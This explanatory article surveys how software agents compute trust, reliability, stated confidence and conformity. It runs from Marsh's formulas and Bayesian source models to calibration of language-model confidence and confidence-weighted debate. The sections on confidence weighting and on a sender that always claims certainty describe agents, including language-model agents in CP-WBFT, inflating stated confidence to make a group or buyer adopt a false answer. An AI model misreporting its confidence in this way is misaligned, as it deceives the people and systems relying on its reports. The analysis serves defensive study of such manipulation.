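# How Software Agents Quantify Trust, Reliability and Conformity

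## What trust, reliability and conformity mean between agents

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions and exchanges messages with other agents in a multi-agent system. In an open system, such as an electronic marketplace, the agents serve different owners with different aims, and they can enter or leave at any time. They depend on one another but lack the information to predict what the others will do. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey of the field, defines trust as an agent's belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will return a favour, even though it could gain more by defecting. Stephen Marsh's 1994 formalisation was an early attempt to represent such a belief as a number that a program can store and compare, and many models have followed.

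### One purchase and its numbers

A Buyer agent needs a batch of temperature sensors, and two Seller agents each offer one. Seller 1 claims that its batch meets the specification and attaches the figure 0.9 to the claim. The Buyer has checked ten earlier claims by Seller 1 and found six right, so it estimates a 0.6 probability that this one is right. It can also ask three Witness agents that have bought from the same Sellers before.

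The Buyer's 0.6 is trust (T), the receiver's rating of a message's source. The Seller's 0.9 is stated confidence (c), the sender's rating of its own information. The two can differ, and a Seller can raise c just by typing a larger number.

Conformity is also a property of the Buyer, but it appears only when the Buyer faces a group. Suppose all three Witnesses put the chance that the batch is good at 0.2. If the Buyer lowers its own estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 because the Witnesses agree with each other, it has moved halfway to their view, so its conformity on this occasion is 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is its self-weight, the share of influence it gives its own view.

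Seller 1's measured reliability is the rate at which its claims turn out right. None of the agents can know this rate. The Buyer sees only the claims it has checked, and a Seller with a long-run rate of either 0.5 or 0.75 could easily get six out of ten right. An experimenter running a simulation can know the rate by fixing it in advance.

Schlechta (2018), in *A Reliability Theory of Truth*, illustrates the difficulty with a weather station in Siberia, where an operator reads a thermometer and reports the temperature over a noisy telephone line. If an automatic recorder keeps the correct temperature, a later comparison shows how good the report was. Schlechta uses the recorder only to explain the idea and then drops it. With two operators on two lines and no recorder, agreement raises the reliability of both reports and disagreement lowers it. Agreement is a weaker check than a record of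 the truth because two sources can confirm each other while making the same mistake, as when two Witnesses rely on the same faulty test rig.

### Where the numbers come apart

The table shows three invented Sellers, each of which makes a long series of yes-or-no claims about its goods.

| Seller | Stated confidence | Share of its beliefs that are right | Share of its statements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
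| Sure but wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hesitant but accurate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accurate, sure and lying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches measured reliability. A calibrated Seller is right on 80% of the claims it makes with 0.8 confidence. The sure but wrong Seller overstates its reliability by 0.45, and the hesitant one understates it by 0.30. A Buyer that compared offers by stated confidence alone would pass over the hesitant Seller, the only one in the table worth listening to.

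The liar has a different fault. It knows which of its batches are defective, is rightly sure of it, and reports the opposite. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, give the vocabulary for this case. They split trust in a source into beliefs about the links between what the source says, what it believes and what is true:

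- Sincerity: if the Seller says p, it believes p.
- Competence: if the Seller believes p, p is true.
- Validity: if the Seller says p, p is true.

A Buyer that accepts both sincerity and competence can infer validity from them, but competence alone is not enough. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a patient who trusts a doctor's competence in diagnosing cancer but suspects that the doctor wants to spare patients bad news. When the doctor reports that there is no cancer, the patient does not believe it. Validity can also hold without sincerity or competence, as when a doctor who has neither passes on the diagnosis of an assistant who has both.

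Reliability, when measured as the share of a source's statements that are true, measures validity but misses what the source leaves out. A Seller whose every statement is true may still not mention a cracked casing. To be reassured by the Seller's silence, the Buyer needs what Amgoud and Demolombe call trust in completeness, the belief that if something is true, the source will report it. Their example is a guard whose job is to warn residents when the lift fails. If residents trust the guard's completeness and hear no warning, they infer that the lift is working.

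How much an agent conforms can also differ from how much it trusts the others. Suppose that all three Witnesses call the batch defective, and that the Buyer trusts each of them at 0.5 on such questions, whether the batch is good or defective. Each report is then equally likely in either case, so by Bayes' rule the Buyer's estimate stays at 0.6 after one report or three independent ones. A Buyer that drops to 0.4 anyway has conformed to a majority that it does not trust. A Buyer with a self-weight of 1 fails in the opposite way, ignoring the Witnesses even if it trusts each of them at 0.9.

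### Whom, for what, and in which role

In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) describes trust as a directional relationship in which a trustor relies on a trustee. Only the trustor has to be able to make assessments, so the trustee can be a person, a piece of information or a cryptographic key. According to *A Classification of Trust Systems*, trust is subjective and therefore asymmetric, so a buyer's trust in a seller can differ from the seller's trust in the buyer.

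The two directions of trust may even rest on different events. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a simulated market in network bandwidth in which customers adjust their trust in a supplier by comparing the bandwidth they asked for with the bandwidth that arrived. Suppliers adjust their trust in a customer according to how much of the delivered bandwidth the customer used. Unused capacity lowers their trust because it suggests that the customer asked for more than it needed.

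A trust value also applies only to a particular task, which Jøsang calls its scope. Schlechta treats a good chemist who is a poor mathematician as two agents, and does the same with a thermometer that is accurate only above freezing. Similarly, the Buyer would keep one value for Seller 1's sensors and another for its batteries. Finer divisions leave less evidence for each value. If ten purchases are spread evenly over five kinds of goods, the Buyer has only two observations for each kind.

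To assess the Witnesses, the Buyer also needs Jøsang's distinction between functional trust, the belief that an agent will perform a task well, and referral trust, the belief that it will recommend someone who does. In Jøsang's example, Alice asks Bob to name a good car mechanic, and Bob names Eric. Alice needs referral trust in Bob, whose own skill with engines does not matter, and on his advice she forms functional trust in Eric. Both kinds of trust have the same scope, car repair. The Buyer therefore needs to record two values for any agent that both sells and reports on others, since Seller 2 might ship excellent sensors and still have a strong reason to disparage Seller 1.

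### Other meanings of "reliability"

The meaning of "reliability" varies across the literature and from model to model. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) notes that some researchers equate it with trust, while others assume only that it influences trust.

*TRR* (Rosaci, Sarné and Garruzzo, 2011) defines reliability as what a trustor concludes from its own dealings with a trustee, and bases reputation on the opinions of other agents. For each category of service, the trustor stores a reliability value from 0 to 1 and the number of past interactions. Trust is a weighted average of reliability and reputation. The Buyer's ten checks on Seller 1 would count towards reliability, and the Witnesses' opinions would count towards reputation.

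*Unifying Trust, Honour and Reliability* (Debenham and Sierra, 2008) instead uses "trust" only for how closely an agent carries out the contracts it has signed, and "honour" for the integrity of the information and promises that agents exchange while they argue over a deal. Reliability is the receiver's estimate of how correct a sender's information is. In the paper's example, a sender announces that the price of fish will rise by 10%, but it rises by 9%. Once the receiver learns the true figure, it adjusts the sender's reliability by comparing the effect the announcement had on its own probabilities with the effect the truth would have had.

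Schlechta uses "reliability" most broadly. It runs from −1 to 1 and applies to messages as well as agents, which include thermometers, telephone lines and theories. One part of the long definition also lets an agent mark its own messages as doubtful, as a thermometer might outside its intended range.

From here on, measured reliability means, as in the purchase example, the actual rate of right statements or good deliveries, which every agent has to estimate. Rosaci and colleagues use "reliability" for an estimate that is called trust from direct experience here, and Debenham and Sierra use it for what is called trust in a source of information. An agent's doubt about its own message is called low stated confidence.

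### Beliefs behind the number

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to models that reduce trust to a number. They describe trust as a set of beliefs that the trustor holds about the trustee in relation to some goal. The Buyer must believe that the Seller is able to supply working sensors (competence) and intends to supply them (willingness). It should also believe that the Seller will stick to that intention and is confident of its own ability. This is one way stated confidence affects trust, since a Seller that doubts its own ability gives the Buyer a reason to doubt it too.

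Castelfranchi and Falcone do compute a degree of trust, as a product of belief strengths that they assume to be independent:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity covers outside conditions, and willingness is the product of intention and persistence. Suppose opportunity is 0.9 for both Sellers, Seller 1 has ability 0.95 and willingness 0.6, and Seller 2 has ability 0.6 and willingness 0.95. Multiplying the three values gives 0.51 for each Seller. A Buyer that stores only 0.51 cannot tell which belief is weak or choose a remedy. Payment on delivery gives Seller 1 a reason to perform but doesn't help Seller 2, which needs a simpler order or better equipment. If a port closure has lowered opportunity, the remedy is another carrier.

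A single trust value also can't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, because both lower it in the same way. *Trusting the messenger because of the message* proposes using the observed quality of information to update estimates of a source's competence and sincerity separately.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a subjective probability. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust adds nothing to the calculation of risk, and they concede that he would be right if trust were only a probability. Their example is an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, and he knows that the colour of the boy's car is irrelevant. They argue that a bare probability cannot explain why the boy's character bears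 on the risk and the colour of his car does not.

Modellers reply that the Buyer still has to pick a Seller. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) lists as a fundamental assumption of trust research that a trustor always prefers the most trustworthy trustee, which requires a way to rank them. A Seller with ability 0.95 and willingness 0.6 cannot be ranked against one with ability 0.6 and willingness 0.95 until someone decides how to weigh ability against willingness, and any consistent ranking of a finite list of Sellers amounts to giving each a single score. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which builds on promise theory and describes agents by the promises they make and keep, also condenses past dealings into one value. That value determines whether to engage at all, and a separate quantity governs how closely to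 monitor progress.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a Buyer can store its beliefs separately and multiply them only when it has to choose, as Castelfranchi and Falcone's own formula allows. The main difficulty is that separate beliefs need more evidence. A late delivery does not show whether the Seller could not or would not deliver on time, and ten purchases that support one rough estimate will hardly support four. Ramchurn and colleagues add that reasoning about every factor can take a lot of computation, and that the account is modelled on humans, who are not always rational. They suggest that direct experience and reputation could supply the core beliefs.

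*Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) examines how an artificial agent can use observable signs to decide how far to trust a human teammate. It proposes judging competence from performance, and willingness partly from how often the person abandons a task or acts against their word. The paper presents a conceptual model and a preliminary user study, so it suggests what to measure but offers no evidence yet that these measures predict behaviour.

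Ranking agents by trust does not settle whether to depend on one of them, however many beliefs the score combines. Jøsang separates reliability trust, the estimated chance that the trustee will perform, from decision trust, the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. A person who refuses to climb down an old rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill will use it in a real fire, because staying inside is then more dangerous, even though their estimate of the rope's reliability is the same.

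When offers differ in their stakes, the Buyer may do better with the Seller it trusts less. Suppose it trusts Seller 1 at 0.9 and Seller 2 at 0.7, and a good batch from either is worth a gain of 10. Seller 1 demands payment in advance, so a bad batch costs the Buyer 100. Seller 2 accepts payment after inspection, so a bad batch costs 5. The expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 with Seller 1 and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 with Seller 2. Castelfranchi and Falcone also let the trustor set a ceiling on acceptable damage. The Buyer declines any deal whose possible damage exceeds that ceiling, however much it trusts the Seller and however large the possible gain.

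## How a receiver weighs a sender's stated confidence

Seller 1 tells the Buyer that its batch meets the specification and gives its confidence as 0.9. The Buyer must then use this message to update its own belief about the batch. Becker and Corkill (2007) observed that designers of multi-agent systems often hide this step in ad hoc rules, leave it to a trust model or make assumptions that avoid it.

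### The simple blend

The simplest rule mixes the sender's number with the receiver's own:

new belief = T × c + (1 − T) × prior

The prior is the Buyer's belief before the message arrives. With a prior of 0.5, trust of 0.6 and stated confidence of 0.9, the new belief is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. With the same prior, trust of 0.9 and stated confidence of 0.6, it is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. Trust times confidence is 0.54 in both cases, so the difference comes from the weight on the prior, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The more trusting Buyer therefore ends up close to the Seller's stated confidence of 0.6.

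The formula follows from probability theory if T is the probability that the Buyer should adopt the Seller's number as it stands, and if the message otherwise carries no information, leaving the Buyer with its prior. Subjective logic, a formalism for combining reports, records the remaining 1 − T as uncertainty instead of assigning it to the prior. The formula also assumes that the message doesn't change T and that the Seller's number already takes into account everything the Buyer knows.

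That last assumption often fails. Suppose the Buyer's own test has raised its belief to 0.8, and the Seller, starting from 0.5 and using a different test, reports 0.7. Both results are evidence in the batch's favour, and if the tests are independent and sound, Bayes' rule combines them to give about 0.90. The blend with T = 0.6 instead lowers the Buyer's belief to 0.74, because its result always lies between the prior and c.

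### Sources that may answer at random

In a model published by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, trust changes along with belief. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain it and test it against a rival. The source says only "yes" or "no", with no confidence attached. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source says "yes" with probability a whatever the truth is, and a is usually set at 0.5, like a coin toss. T is the receiver's probability that the source is the reliable kind. After a "yes", Bayes' rule gives:

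new belief = prior × (T + (1 − T) × a) / [prior × (T + (1 − T) × a) + (1 − prior) × (1 − T) × a]

new trust = prior × T / [prior × T + (1 − T) × a]

With T = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the same "yes" has very different effects on different Buyers:

| Prior | Belief after "yes" | Trust after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Trust falls in the last row because the Buyer compares two explanations of the message. If the batch has only a 0.1 chance of being good, a reliable Seller would say "yes" with probability 0.1 and a coin-tosser with probability 0.5. The "yes" is five times as likely from the coin-tosser, so the odds that the Seller is reliable drop from 1.5 to 0.3, a probability of 0.23.

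The model's new belief equals the blend with c = 1 if T is the trust *after* the message. Here, that is 0.23 × 1 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 0.31. A Buyer that used its old trust of 0.6 would reach 0.64, more than twice as high, because it would not lower its trust in the Seller in response to the surprising message.

That reasoning can mislead a Buyer whose prior is wrong. Suppose Seller 1 is perfectly accurate and truthfully reports that two different batches are good, when the Buyer gave each a 0.1 chance of being good. The Buyer's trust in the Seller falls from 0.6 to 0.23 after the first report and to 0.06 after the second. The Buyer's own mistakes caused this fall, and it will now ignore the Seller on other batches too.

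Other sources can restore trust in Seller 1. If a second, independent source, also trusted at 0.6, says "yes" about the first batch, trust in Seller 1 rises from 0.23 to 0.48, and a third such source raises it to 0.66. Madsen, who compares human judgements with the model, notes that the model predicts this kind of U-shaped change in trust in certain circumstances.

The result also depends on a, the probability that an unreliable sender says "yes". An unreliable Seller is more likely to praise every batch than to toss a coin, so a = 1. A "yes" then raises a prior of 0.5 only to 0.71, and trust in the Seller falls from 0.6 to 0.43 even though the message was not surprising.

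T here is the probability that a source is reliable, which differs from the share of its claims that are correct because a source that guesses is still right half the time. A source with T = 0.6 will be right 80% of the time. A Buyer that has found six of Seller 1's ten claims right should therefore enter T = 0.2, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it enters 0.6, it will believe the Seller far too readily.

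### Sources that may be systematically wrong

A coin-tosser is the worst source that Bovens and Hartmann's basic model can represent. Laputa, a model and simulation program by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. Angere (2010), in *Knowledge in a Social Network*, set out the formal model. The receiver spreads its trust over every degree of reliability, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). If the mean of that spread is m, a "yes" gives:

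new belief = m × prior / [m × prior + (1 − m) × (1 − prior)]

When m is 0.5, the message changes nothing, and when m is below 0.5, a "yes" counts as evidence for "no". In *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, Vallinder and Olsson (2014) show that a receiver's trust in a source rises after a message the receiver already thought more likely true than false, and falls after one it thought more likely false, however much it trusted the source before. They deny that this is confirmation bias, since the rule treats supporting and opposing messages symmetrically. They intend the model for cases such as strangers communicating online, where nobody has a track record yet.

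Merdes and colleagues tested whether such updating helps. In each run, a simulated agent received ten reports on one question from a single source and revised both its belief and its trust after each report. The source's true reliability and the base rate at which the claim was true each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The agents began with a mean trust of about two thirds. Another agent kept its trust fixed at 0.66.

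When the agents started with a belief of 0.5, the fixed-trust agent was about as accurate as those using either model. None of them learned that a source was a systematic liar, although Laputa can represent one. A small example shows why. A batch is defective, and a lying Seller says twice that it is good. With a prior of 0.5 and a typical spread of trust with mean 0.67, the first lie raises the Buyer's belief to 0.67 and leaves trust unchanged. The second lie agrees with what the Buyer believes, so belief rises to 0.80 and trust to 0.70, and each further lie raises trust again.

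Telling the agents the true base rate helped those using Laputa recognise liars, mostly when the claim was almost always true or almost always false, but the gain in accuracy was limited. With highly reliable sources and extreme base rates, Laputa did worse than fixed trust because the agents relied so heavily on their expectations that they nearly ignored the reports.

In these tests, both models processed reports one at a time. Bovens and Hartmann's original version considers all reports on a question together. If a source says "yes", then "no", then "yes", it cannot be perfectly reliable, so trust drops to zero and belief returns to the prior. Considering the reports together avoids a flaw of step-by-step updating, in which their order affects the result. But the agent must remember every report and redo the calculation when a new one arrives, and Merdes and colleagues argue that the trust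 it learns this way does not affect its belief in the claim.

They trace the shared weakness to *expectation-based* updating, which judges a source by what the receiver already believes. *Outcome-based* updating instead compares the source's past claims with what turned out to be true, as one can with pregnancy test results. Outcome-based updating is clearly better for a Buyer that can inspect delivered sensors. Expectations matter mainly when outcomes arrive late or never.

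### Overrating one's own inquiry

In Laputa, an agent also has a degree of trust in its own inquiry, such as the Buyer's test rig, and updates that trust by the same rule. Vallinder and Olsson asked whether the trust should match the inquiry's true reliability. They simulated groups of 20 agents over 100 steps and measured how far the average belief in the true answer rose. The agents started with random beliefs and, in the first experiment, did not communicate.

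Agents did better when they overrated their own reliability. When their inquiry was right 60% of the time, raising their trust in it from 0.6 to 0.7 increased the gain by 70%. The same 0.1 increase above true reliability added 19% when inquiry was right 70% of the time and 9% when it was right 80% of the time.

Vallinder and Olsson attribute this to a "spiral of distrust". A rig that is right 60% of the time will sometimes give several wrong results in a row. A Buyer that loses confidence in both the batch and the rig may end up with trust below 0.5, after which it treats correct results as evidence for the wrong answer. Higher initial trust makes the spiral less likely. The pattern in the figures fits this explanation, though they point out that diminishing returns as trust approaches 1 could also produce it.

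Exaggerating an instrument's reliability benefits agents that judge their instruments by their own expectations. A Buyer that calibrated its rig on batches of known quality would have little reason to do so.

Agents rarely benefited from overrating others, and the best level of trust in other agents' messages was between 0.5 and 0.6, because those messages reflected the senders' random starting beliefs as well as their inquiries. When all agents started with beliefs between 0.5 and 1, leaning towards the truth, nearly all converged on it at every tested trust level above 0.52. Less favourable starting points can split a group. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* describes simulations by Olsson in which communication polarized ideally rational agents under plausible conditions.

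### One combined value, or no number at all

Basheer, Ahmad and colleagues (2015), in *Certainty, trust and evidence*, combine trust and certainty into a single value they call confidence, which therefore covers more than the sender's stated figure. They use evidence to check both components and distinguish a local confidence scheme from a global one. They exclude the opinions of untrusted agents entirely, arguing that those agents' certainty may be worthless. Basheer, Ahmad and Tang (2015), in *A fuzzy framework for modelling confidence in multi-agent system*, represent the importance of trust and certainty with fuzzy logic, which uses degrees rather than sharp categories. They want to protect agents from others that hide information or lie.

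Discarding opinions from senders below a trust cutoff prevents many untrusted messages from adding up to a large effect, as they can in the blend. A message with T = 0.1 and c = 1 moves a Buyer from 0.5 to only 0.55, but ten such messages applied one after another move it to 0.83. However, a cutoff also excludes accurate agents with short or unlucky records. Combining T and c into a single score also makes it impossible to tell from the score which of them is the source of doubt.

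Robert Demolombe's logic uses no numbers and treats each source of doubt separately. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi, 1999) summarises how it distinguishes sincerity from competence, which it calls credibility. Stated confidence is relevant at most to credibility, not to sincerity. The logic also divides completeness into vigilance (believing p whenever p is true) and co-operativity (telling the receiver what one believes). If a Seller doesn't mention a cracked casing, it either missed the crack or chose not to report it, and a better inspection would help only in the first case.

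Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, limit trust to areas of expertise. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient trusts the doctor to tell sickness from health, but not diamonds from glass. Before revising her beliefs, she widens the report to include every situation she does not trust the doctor to distinguish from the reported one. "Sick, and not a diamond" becomes just "sick", and she still believes the jewel is a diamond.

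Booth and Hunter prove that the method can reward overstatement. Suppose a lamp takes two batteries, one from you and one from an adversary. It shines brightly if both work and dimly if only one does. You believe that yours works. The adversary tests the lamp in private and says that its own battery works. You don't accept this, because the adversary may have seen a dim light that came from your battery. If it says that both batteries work, you do accept it, because you trust it to recognise a bright light. An adversary that wants you to believe its battery works therefore has a reason to claim that both do.

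### How language-model agents produce a confidence figure

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a language-model agent is to ask for one along with the answer. A designer can also calculate one from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens, or word pieces, of its answer. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, multiply the probabilities of the n answer tokens and take the nth root, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6. The third option is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. A Buyer will rarely have the access to a stranger's agent that token probabilities and probes require, so in an open market it usually gets only the stated figure.

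Researchers mainly use two measures to judge stated confidence. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The Brier score is the average of (c − outcome)², where c is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that good calibration can be useless. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6 has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a receiver tell which answers are wrong.

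Recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about the same as claiming certainty every time and being wrong on 37% of the questions. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

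Other studies found stronger overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reported that stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities, though the excess depended on the task. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so a receiver learns almost nothing from their stated confidence.

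The models may contain better information about their accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the activations, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence followed this signal reduced calibration error.

Training can also improve calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358. After training, most wrong answers came with low confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trained debating agents to state calibrated confidence from 0 to 10, with targets based on how consistently a model answers when asked repeatedly.

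The same confidence figure can still mean different things from agents in different roles. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied a Constructor agent and an Auditor agent that debated how to score work against a rubric. Another model judged the reasoning of both. Confidence read from token probabilities separated critical reasoning failures from sound reasoning with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. AUROC is the chance that the measure ranks a random failure as more suspect than a random sound case, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A system that applied the same confidence threshold to both agents would catch the Auditor's failures much less reliably.

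### What confidence weighting gains

Lin and Hooi built ConfMAD, a debate system in which two models exchange answers, reasons and confidence scores from 0 to 100. The models answer separately, then take turns responding for two rounds. The system recalibrates the confidence scores before using them, and adopts the final answer with the higher score. One recalibration method, Platt scaling, converts a raw score s into 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)), with A and B fitted on a separate set of answers whose correctness is known.

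The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini debated either LLaMA-3.1-70B or Phi-4, and the last column uses stated confidence after Platt scaling.

| Partner and benchmark | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, BIGGSM (arithmetic) | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.655 |
| LLaMA, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.767 |
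| LLaMA, MMLU (knowledge) | 0.820 | 0.783 | 0.831 |
| LLaMA, MATH | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.725 |
| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 0.760 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Phi-4, BBH | 0.718 | 0.738 | 0.781 |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 0.782 | 0.805 | 0.834 |
| Phi-4, MATH | 0.730 | 0.755 | 0.784 |

Sharing confidence raised the accuracy of debate by three to five percentage points in every row of the table. Part of this gain comes from how the system settles disagreements, since without confidence scores it chooses at random between two debaters that still disagree. The debates themselves also improved, because each model's own final answers were more accurate when the models shared confidence. Debate with shared confidence sometimes gained little over the better model working alone, and on arithmetic Phi-4 did better without a partner.

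Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, put more weight on confidence. Their method, CP-WBFT, is meant to handle Byzantine faults, in which some agents may behave arbitrarily badly. Classical protocols tolerate such faults only when they affect fewer than a third of the agents. In CP-WBFT, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. In one example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and the group chooses 6.

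When six of seven agents were faulty and all could communicate directly, confidence from probes raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. When the agents formed a star with a faulty agent at its centre, only 29% ended up with the right answer, although the group's answer was still correct every time. Confidence obtained by asking the agents was less dependable. It raised the share from 70% to 90% on mathematics questions in fully connected groups, but lowered it from 17% to 4% on safety questions in the same star.

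We can learn little from these results about agents that lie about their confidence. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones, and their "malicious" agents were weaker models that made more mistakes but didn't inflate their confidence to win. A single agent that did so would be very dangerous under this rule. If six honest agents state 0.9 and a liar states 1 in a fully connected group, all six adopt the liar's answer.

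### A sender that always claims certainty

The blend has the same weakness in a milder form. For any trust above zero, a higher c produces a higher belief. For example, a Buyer with a prior of 0.5 might trust two Sellers at 0.6 each. An honest Seller that is 90% sure of its batch states c = 0.9, which raises the Buyer's belief to 0.74. A liar that knows its batch is defective states c = 1, which raises the belief to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, so the Buyer chooses the defective batch. If the Buyer applies the blend again each time the liar repeats the claim, its belief climbs to 0.92 and then 0.97. The lie raises the Buyer's belief unless T = 0, which fits an argument reported by Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi that deception can succeed only when the victim trusts the liar.

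A receiver can detect exaggeration by scoring a sender's past stated confidence against outcomes. Suppose half of a Seller's batches are good and it can't tell which. If it states 0.5 each time, its Brier score is 0.25, and if it always states 1, its score is 0.5, where lower is better. A sender that assigns a claim probability q gets its best expected score by stating q, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. This gives the Seller a reason to be honest only if it values a good score more than the sale.

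The Buyer can also correct the stated confidence itself by replacing each value with the share of past claims at that level that proved right. For the Seller that always states 1 and is right half the time, c becomes 0.5, and the blend leaves a prior of 0.5 unchanged. An honest Seller's 0.9 stays at 0.9. The Buyer should then stop lowering T for the same past errors, or it will count them twice. T should now express only the remaining doubt, mainly about whether the record still applies to the present deal.

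The correction needs a fair number of outcomes at each level of confidence. A receiver also can't tell from a Seller's record whether the Seller is reporting its confidence honestly on cheap batches so that it can falsely claim certainty once, on an expensive batch.

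## Computing trust from direct experience

To weigh a Seller's message, the Buyer needs a value for T. If it has bought from that Seller before, it can compute T from its own record of good and bad deliveries. It then needs a rule for deciding whether to buy based on that value.

### Marsh's formulas

In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) represents an agent's trust in another as a number from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excludes +1 because it would mean blind trust, in which the agent no longer considers the other agent at all.

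Marsh separates an agent's *general trust* in a partner, which covers all their dealings, from its *situational trust* in that partner for one particular job:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility, from −1 to 1, is what the agent expects to gain. Importance, from 0 to 1, is how much the job matters to the agent at that moment. The agent cooperates if situational trust is above a threshold:

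threshold = importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust)

The agent estimates general trust using the trust values it remembers from similar situations. An optimist takes the highest, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean. Suppose the Buyer remembers values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 for Seller 1, and sets utility at 0.9, importance at 0.8, risk at 0.8 and competence at 0.7.

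| Disposition | General trust | Situational trust | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.71 | Refuse |
| Realist | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | Refuse |
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Buy |

Higher general trust both raises situational trust and lowers the threshold. In Marsh's simulations of agents with these dispositions, pessimists that started with too little trust never cooperated. Agents that could remember only one past value all behaved alike, because the highest, lowest and mean of a single number are the same.

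Marsh noted several cases where the formulas give odd results. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a harmful job (utility −0.5) with a distrusted partner (−0.5) produces the same situational trust as a useful job (0.5) with a trusted one (0.5). The threshold formula can give worse results. With importance 1, risk 1, competence 0.3 and general trust −0.8, the divisor is −0.5 and the threshold drops to −2. If utility is 0.9, situational trust is −0.72. This is above the threshold, so the agent cooperates with a partner it strongly distrusts at the highest possible risk. When competence and distrust cancel, the formula divides by zero. Marsh suggested that later versions might take trust out of the threshold again.

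Marsh's use of importance also causes problems. When importance is zero, situational trust and the threshold are both zero, and Marsh concluded that the agent would then always cooperate. Above zero, importance has no effect on the decision, because it multiplies both situational trust and the threshold and cancels out. For urgent jobs, Marsh proposed dividing by importance instead, so that the threshold falls as importance rises. But importance is never above 1, so dividing by it gives a higher threshold than multiplying by it, a result Marsh called paradoxical.

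Marsh also considered including the agent's estimate of how much the partner trusts it, since trustworthy people tend to trust others. But the agent can't observe that trust, and the same reasoning would require estimating the partner's estimate, and so on without end.

Marsh traced many of the formulas' faults to the range of values and the use of multiplication, and treated the formulas as a first attempt, preferring "to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise". A more basic problem is that the formulas include no principled way to set how far one good or bad outcome should move trust. Marsh adjusted trust by fixed steps and named this as a critical area for further work.

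### Counting good and bad outcomes

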